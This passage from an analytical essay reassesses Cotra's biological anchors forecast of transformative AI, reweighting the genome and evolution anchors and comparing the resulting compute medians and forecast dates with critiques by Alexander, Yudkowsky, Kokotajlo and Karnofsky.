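
Moravec's paradox is therefore a reason to lower the evolution anchor's weight less than the models' abilities would otherwise suggest, but not to leave it at 10%. Of the two invented forecasters who updated on a model's abilities, one found the evidence 30 times more likely under the short-horizon anchor than under the evolution anchor, and the other only twice as likely. The geometric mean of these ratios is about eight. Applying it to Cotra's weights, with the likelihoods already used for the three horizons, leaves the evolution anchor with between 2% and 3%. Allowing a little for the chance that dexterity takes a great deal of compute, 3% seems reasonable. This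 matches Hobbhahn's figure, which he reached by a different argument. Someone fully persuaded by Erdil agrees closely with the second forecaster and should keep about 7%.

### The genome anchor

The genome anchor also assumes a search for a good learner, but a far more efficient one. Cotra used the same formula as for the neural-network anchors, with three inputs:

- The model runs at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain's rate.
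- It has 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome.
- The horizon is between 1 and 32 subjective years, with a middle value of about 5.5 years, or 1.7e8 seconds.

Her data rule then gives about 7e8 data points, roughly one per parameter, so the requirement is

1e16 × 1.7e8 × 7e8 ≈ 1.2e33 FLOP.

Her stated median is 3e33, and Epoch AI's figure of 1e33 is closer to this result.

The calculation describes learning on two levels. On the inner level, a brain-sized model spends several subjective years learning a difficult skill. It gets a score only at the end, and the outer level uses that score to adjust the 7.5e8 numbers that determine how the model learns. Each trial takes 1e16 × 1.7e8, or 1.7e24 FLOP, which is close to the raw lifetime figure. The anchor therefore amounts to about 700 million lifetimes of computation, each one step in a search for a better learner. Epoch AI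 explains that the search can be much shorter than evolution's because it follows gradients, and that only long horizons make sense here because a genome gets such sparse feedback.

The genome anchor can be read in two ways. Cotra was very skeptical of the first, in which researchers could design such a compact model within a few years. Each parameter would have to account for about 13 million FLOP per subjective second, compared with about 30 in her neural-network anchors. Designing the model would be closer to ordinary programming than to machine learning, and researchers would need to know much more about how a brain develops. She also saw little evidence that gradient descent could search such a compressed space effectively. If it couldn't, training would need far more trials.

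She also proposed checking the anchor against a mouse-sized model. A mouse has about as many base pairs in its genome as a person, so the anchor implies that training this model also takes about 7.5e8 data points. If each data point lasts an hour and the model runs at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, training it to pick up new games quickly should take 2.7e23 FLOP, which would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build such models, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

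GPT-6 Astra can now learn small unfamiliar games, but this does little to support the genome anchor. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it is a large network trained mostly on text, like its predecessors. No leading developer is known to train models the way the anchor describes. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has more than 500 times as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and Meta adjusted them after every batch of text rather than waiting years for a score.

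On the second reading, the model is an ordinary large network, and the genome only indicates how many of its lessons have to last for years. Cotra found this reading more plausible, and it does not require a new architecture. But the genome's size is an odd way to estimate that number. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* accepts that biology can limit how complex a learning algorithm has to be, but argues that the genome anchor makes no sense, because the existence of a simple learning algorithm is almost no evidence of how hard it is to find one.

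### If AI systems search for better training methods

AI agents that design and test new training methods would put the anchor's two levels into practice. The outer level would be the agents' search, and each trial would be a training run. The compute needed for such a search is the number of trials multiplied by the compute per trial, but there is no reason to think agents would need 700 million trials, because they can read earlier results, work out why a method failed and rule out bad ideas with small experiments.

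Suppose AI agents found a learner as good as a person after 10,000 trials of 1e24 FLOP each. The whole search would have taken 1e28 FLOP, which is the median of the adjusted lifetime anchor and a hundred-thousandth of the genome anchor's median. A forecaster who counted only the final training run, as Cotra's definition does, would estimate the requirement at 1e24 FLOP. Successful AI-run research would therefore support the lifetime anchor more than the genome anchor. The genome anchor would gain support only if the search kept failing through an enormous number of full-length trials.

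People still seem to supply most of the judgement, as the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests. Agents with poor judgement need more trials, but still far fewer than one for every byte of the genome.

The evidence on long tasks also counts against the genome anchor, which assumes that training takes hundreds of millions of lessons, each lasting years. The long-horizon anchor makes a similar assumption and lost about half its weight for that reason. Halving the genome anchor's weight as well brings it from 10% to 5%. The exact figure has little effect on the median requirement, because the genome anchor's median is only one order of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor's.

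## Revised weights and their effect on the compute estimate

Reweighting the anchors to reflect the evidence since 2020 has a limited effect on their combined median compute requirement. Even weights that strongly favor short horizons lower it by less than three orders of magnitude, which brings the forecast date of transformative AI forward by two to five years. The growth of effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) mattered more to Cotra's 2020 forecast than the weights did.

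### Three sets of weights

The table compares Cotra's weights, the same weights updated after a run equivalent to 1.2e29 FLOP failed, and an illustrative set for someone who treats models' success at long tasks as very strong evidence for a short horizon.

| | 2020 weights | After the failed run | Short-horizon set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1.6% | 10% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 17.9% | 50% |
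| Genome | 10% | 10.6% | 5% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 32.2% | 20% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Evolution | 10% | 10.8% | 2% |
| All of these are too low | 10% | 10.8% | 8% |
| **10th percentile (FLOP)** | 6e29 | 8e30 | 6e29 |
| **Median (FLOP)** | 7e34 | 2e35 | 3e32 |
| **90th percentile (FLOP)** | No finite value | No finite value | 2e40 |
| **90th percentile if one of the six anchors is right (FLOP)** | 1e40 | 2e40 | 4e36 |

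The percentiles come from the simplified curves used in the earlier calculation for a failed run, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. In the last two columns, each curve starts at 1.2e29 FLOP because a run of that size has already failed. In the first two columns, the case where every anchor is too low takes up the top tenth of the distribution, so no amount of compute gives a 90% chance of being enough.

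The failed run raises the median by a factor of about 2.5, because it removes probability only from the low end. The short-horizon set then lowers the median by 2.8 orders of magnitude. Wider curves would bring the medians in the columns closer together. With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the median is about 1e35 in the first column and about 1e33 in the last.

The short-horizon set goes further than the evidence supports. Moving to it from the middle column requires evidence that favors the short horizon over the long one by about nine to one, but models' skill at long tasks supports a ratio closer to three to one. Taken separately, the evidence on each anchor points to weights of about 4% for the lifetime anchor, 26% for the short horizon, 5% for the genome, 31% for the medium horizon, 8% for the long horizon and 3% for evolution. Keeping 10% for the possibility that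 all six anchors are too low, and rescaling to 100%, gives a median of about 1e34 FLOP, a seventh of the 2020 figure. This change is small compared with the middle 80% of the estimate, which covers more than ten orders of magnitude.

### What the shift is worth in years

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the wait until the largest run meets a requirement is

years = log₁₀(requirement / starting compute) / log₁₀(yearly growth).

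*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two growth rates. He reports that the 2020 forecast assumed about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data imply 10.7-fold. (He also gives 3.6-fold as Epoch AI's figure for actual compute alone. Multiplying that by a threefold yearly gain from algorithms gives roughly 10.7.)

| Starting point | Median requirement | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
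|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 FLOP in 2020 | 7e34 (2020 weights) | 21 years (2041) | 11.5 years (2031) |
| 1e23 FLOP in 2020 | 3e32 (short-horizon set) | 17 years (2037) | 9 years (2029) |
| 1.2e29 FLOP in 2025 | 2e35 (after the failed run) | 11 years (2036) | 6 years (2031) |
| 1.2e29 FLOP in 2025 | 3e32 (short-horizon set) | 6 years (2031) | 3 years (2028) |

Starting from 2020, the faster growth rate brings the date forward by ten years with Cotra's weights, while switching to the short-horizon weights brings it forward by four years at the slower rate and two at the faster one. Starting from 2025, the two changes matter about equally, because the target is closer and growth has less time to make a difference. Moving from the middle column's weights to the short-horizon weights brings the date forward by five years at the slower rate and a little under three at the faster one, and changing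 the rate brings it forward by the same amounts.

The weights matter more if growth is about to slow. Suppose that algorithms keep improving threefold a year, actual compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years. A developer starting from Grok 4's cost would then reach the short-horizon set's median with a run costing about $13 billion, and the median in the middle column with one costing about $200 billion. Several companies might pay the first sum, but the second is close to Cotra's limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The difference therefore stays under three years only if somebody keeps paying for larger runs up to that limit.

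### Whether the high and low anchors cancel

The same curves can be used to test Alexander's argument that the high and low anchors cancel out, so keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the estimates.

He is right about the median. Putting 90% on the medium-horizon anchor and 10% on the case where all the anchors are too low gives a median of 6e34 FLOP, compared with 7e34 for the full set. The two medians are close because Cotra's weights are balanced around the medium horizon. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the weight, as do the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the case where all are too low combined.

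Other sets of weights may not balance around the medium horizon. The short-horizon set puts 65% of the weight on anchors below the medium horizon and 15% on anchors above it, so its median falls well below the medium horizon's. Even with Cotra's weights, the anchors on either side offset each other only near the center of the distribution. The 10th percentile is 1e32 FLOP for the medium horizon alone, more than two orders of magnitude above the 6e29 FLOP for the full set.

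Alexander's 2022 experiment on Astral Codex Ten also suggests that the weights have little effect on the median. He favored the lifetime anchor more than Cotra did and the genome anchor less, so he gave the genome anchor no weight and the other five 20% each. With the curves used here, that lowers the median only from 7e34 to 3e34 FLOP. Alexander also lowered the limit on spending to 0.1% of GDP, reduced economic growth to 2% a year and slowed the fall in compute prices, and his median date moved from 2052 to about 2065. Those economic changes must have caused the delay, since his weights slightly lowered the compute requirement.

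### Whether algorithmic progress explains the error

Alexander's other main claim is that the forecast went wrong mostly on algorithmic progress. By his account, Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's data show 200%. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between 1.3-fold and 3-fold annual improvement accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two growth rates. The rest comes from actual compute, partly because Cotra did not allow for longer training runs.

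The yearly rate was only part of the problem, however. Growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches Cotra's median requirement in 2041, but her published median was 2052. Much of that difference comes from the limits in her model, which a rough reconstruction can show:

- Going from 1e23 to 7e34 FLOP takes almost 12 orders of magnitude.
- Spending can supply about 5.5 of them, from $1 million for AlphaStar to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.
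- Algorithms can supply three, the most she allowed for the medium horizon, where the overall median lies.
- Cheaper compute has to supply the remaining 3.3. If prices halve every two and a half years, that takes 28 years, which gives 2048.

In this reconstruction, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress doesn't change the forecast date. At a threefold rate, algorithms reach their limit of three orders of magnitude by 2026 instead of 2040, but the date still depends on cheaper chips. Removing the limit as well, while keeping Cotra's expectations for spending and prices, moves the date to about 2033. Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, but this is true only if the correction also removes the limit. His 2022 experiment is consistent with this, since it used a faster algorithmic rate, with a halving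 every year and a half, and still gave a later date.

He also cites John Crox's recalculation of a later model by Tom Davidson. In 2023, Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development to Cotra's framework, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox got 2030 by making two changes. He used Epoch AI's growth rates, and he lowered the compute needed for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP because he judged that the models of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of research tasks. The growth rates alone moved his starting date of 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. So the compute requirement, which the anchors were meant to estimate, affected that model's result at least as much as the growth rates did.

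Some researchers explain the long timeline differently. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a 2025 discussion started by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one researcher attributed it mainly to the missing feedback from AI to AI research. Alexander replies in effect that this feedback has barely begun. His reply is good for the years up to 2026, because an effect that had hardly started cannot have caused the fast progress so far, but it is weaker for later years, which will determine when transformative AI arrives.

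A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure had fixed the conclusion in advance, so that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the algorithmic rate had been higher. The commenter cites her 2022 revision as evidence, because it shortened her timeline through several changes, none of which was a simple increase in algorithmic progress. Alexander answers that she had little freedom with this parameter because only one suitable study existed. The numbers mostly support him. If she had used that study's 16-month halving time without slowing it down, constant growth would have reached her median requirement in about 2038 instead of 2041. Her judgement added three or four years, but most of the error was already in the study. Social pressure could still have affected the limits, for which she had even less evidence.

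All these explanations depend on the forecast being wrong. Transformative AI has not arrived, so 2052 can be called too late only relative to what many forecasters now expect, and Alexander tests the corrected model against those same expectations. One participant in the 2025 discussion still considered a median around 2050 reasonable for AI that transforms the economy, and gave 2045 as his own. Nobody has yet observed how much compute transformative AI requires, although the fast growth of effective compute has been measured.

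Marius Hobbhahn, who gave the evolution anchor 3%, made a more modest criticism that holds whatever the outcome. He objected that Cotra used single values for price trends and algorithmic progress where she should have used distributions. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had kept Cotra's weights but given equal odds to growth of 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year. The chance that the largest run would be big enough by 2030 is 5% at the first rate and 36% at the second, or about 20% on average. Without knowing the right rate, the forecaster would have more than doubled the chance of about 8% that Cotra's model gave.

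### A median of 2030 from the same spreadsheet

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, recalled in the 2025 discussion that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet parameter by parameter, changed the values he disagreed with, and ended up with a median of about 2030. He had praised her framework highly, comparing it to a climate model and other methods to extending a temperature graph. But he thought the compute requirement should be substantially lower, and he worried that it might fall faster than she projected.

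A forecast of transformative AI in 2030 can rest on very different assumptions about compute. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2020, the median requirement has to be about 4e28 FLOP, close to the adjusted lifetime anchor. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the median requirement can be as high as 2e33 FLOP. In 2020 nobody could tell which was the better reason for expecting 2030. The largest training run of 2025 has since passed 4e28 FLOP, measured in 2020-equivalent terms, without transforming the economy. The combination of slower growth and a low requirement therefore now looks wrong, though the other is still possible.

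Another participant asked why, if the framework can give 2030 as easily as 2050, Kokotajlo did not admit that he starts from an intuition and chooses parameters to fit it. He answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still play a central role. His answer is reasonable, but it gives readers no independent reason to trust the result. The spreadsheet shows the beliefs needed to expect 2030, and each of them needs evidence from outside the spreadsheet.

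The AI Futures Project now uses three measures to estimate the compute needed for a fully automated programmer: METR's time horizons, coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers' work), and the revenue of the leading AI company. It gives coding uplift the most weight.

### Whether the anchors deserve any weight

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which begins with Moravec's 1988 prediction that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs about 1e13 operations a second, then extended the trend in computing power to see when a supercomputer would match it. He was nearly right about the hardware, which reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

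Yudkowsky divides the timing of AI into three unknowns:

- how much computing power is available;
- how much researchers know about building minds;
- how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge.

Forecasters can extend a graph of the first, but he thinks they know almost nothing about the third, and that gap alone is enough to ruin the forecast. A brain and a training run use computation so differently that the amount one uses is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He compares this to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can use 20 watts.

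In a reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Karnofsky says he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, showed insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use, and was approaching the brain's level, and if no better measure was available. He thought computation met these conditions. Since then, the evidence for steady improvement has become much stronger, but the comparison with animals has weakened, because models that run at a small fraction of the brain's estimated rate now do skilled work that no non-human animal can do. This evidence supports treating compute as a driver of progress but gives little reason to treat the brain's computation as the amount required.

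The method also relies on a regular gap between natural and human-made devices. One defender in the 2025 discussion said this assumption worried him most, because its written support was an eight-page document. He wanted more examples and a check that the gap stays similar over time. Solar power suggests that the gap changes. According to Astral Codex Ten, human solar technology was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now.

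Yudkowsky also doubted that forecasters can express new methods as a discount on the compute that old ones need. If algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006, as he took Cotra's rate to imply, then researchers should be able to reproduce any result of 2021 with 2006 techniques and 50 times the compute. Paul Christiano answered with chess data showing that modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation, while hardware had improved by far more than 1,000-fold. But he agreed that 1995 software cannot reach the 2015 standard by running on larger machines. The discount therefore works for estimating the compute new methods save in matching an old result, but not for the anchors' task of estimating how much compute 2020 methods would need to do something no model had done.

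*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a critique by nostalgebraist, who argued that the model amounted to an assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper, since after enough decades of falling prices even rerunning evolution becomes affordable. Alexander finds this puzzling because every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth. But the reconstruction above supports nostalgebraist's description: once spending and algorithms reach their limits, Cotra's median date depends on the price of compute. Nostalgebraist was also right that her estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. The price trend turned out to matter less than he expected, because spending and algorithmic efficiency grew so quickly.

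One reply to Alexander's retrospective makes a more general objection to averaging. It starts with Fermi estimates, in which someone multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically off by a factor of between four and five, which is often good enough. But if one guess has no connection to reality, the result has none either. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with random errors, or when a forecaster knows the realistic options and is unsure which will happen, but not when the process that produced the options is unsound. On this view, including the computation of nematodes in an estimate of human-level AI is a reason to distrust the other anchors too, even though the extreme ones cancel.

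Dropping the three strangest anchors (lifetime, genome and evolution) and sharing their weight among the three neural-network anchors lowers the median only from 7e34 to about 5e34 FLOP. The neural-network anchors all use the same formula and the same estimate of the brain's computing rate. If that formula is wrong, all three are wrong, and changing the weights among them cannot correct the error.

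Evidence can favor one anchor over another, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. The anchors imply different predictions about failed runs and about how much practice long tasks require, and some of those predictions have now been tested against evidence. The anchors should be weighted, but only as a way to organize that evidence. The spread of two orders of magnitude around each median is probably too narrow, and it would be reasonable to assign more than 10% probability to compute requirements that fit none of the anchors, on the low side as well as the high side.

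### Whether the bounds did any work

Karnofsky responds to such criticism by arguing that the anchors limit which forecasts are reasonable but don't give a specific date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by blind trial and error on enormous tasks, and that the method leaves out important factors. He still drew three conclusions largely from the method in 2021.

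| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

Karnofsky said in the 2025 discussion that he now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031, which exceeds his earlier upper limit for 2036. Faster growth in compute explains the change, because the earlier limit depended on a growth assumption unrelated to biology. With Cotra's weights, the largest run has a 23% chance of being big enough by 2036 if its compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2020. The short-horizon weights raise this to between 40% and 50%, still within his earlier range. Keeping Cotra's weights but assuming 10.7-fold growth raises it to nearly 80%.

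The lower limit has held up better. In 2020, many people thought transformative AI was generations away, and the anchors gave them a definite reason to assign it at least a 10% chance by 2036. Cotra's extrapolation of spending also did well. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, and Grok 4 cost about half that. According to a participant in the discussion, forecasters chosen for their good records predicted in 2022 that the largest run of 2024 would cost only $35 million. Cotra's success on spending supports the economic half of the model, but it is weak evidence on whether a brain is a good guide to the compute required.

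Yudkowsky thinks the bounds did harm. He compares them to a well-dressed expert aboard a sinking ship who, just as the passengers start moving toward the lifeboats, announces a 10% chance that it will sink within a week. Karnofsky replies that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was more than enough to justify urgent action and was a much bolder view than most people held at the time. He adds that between 2016 and 2022 he spent considerable time on what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained.
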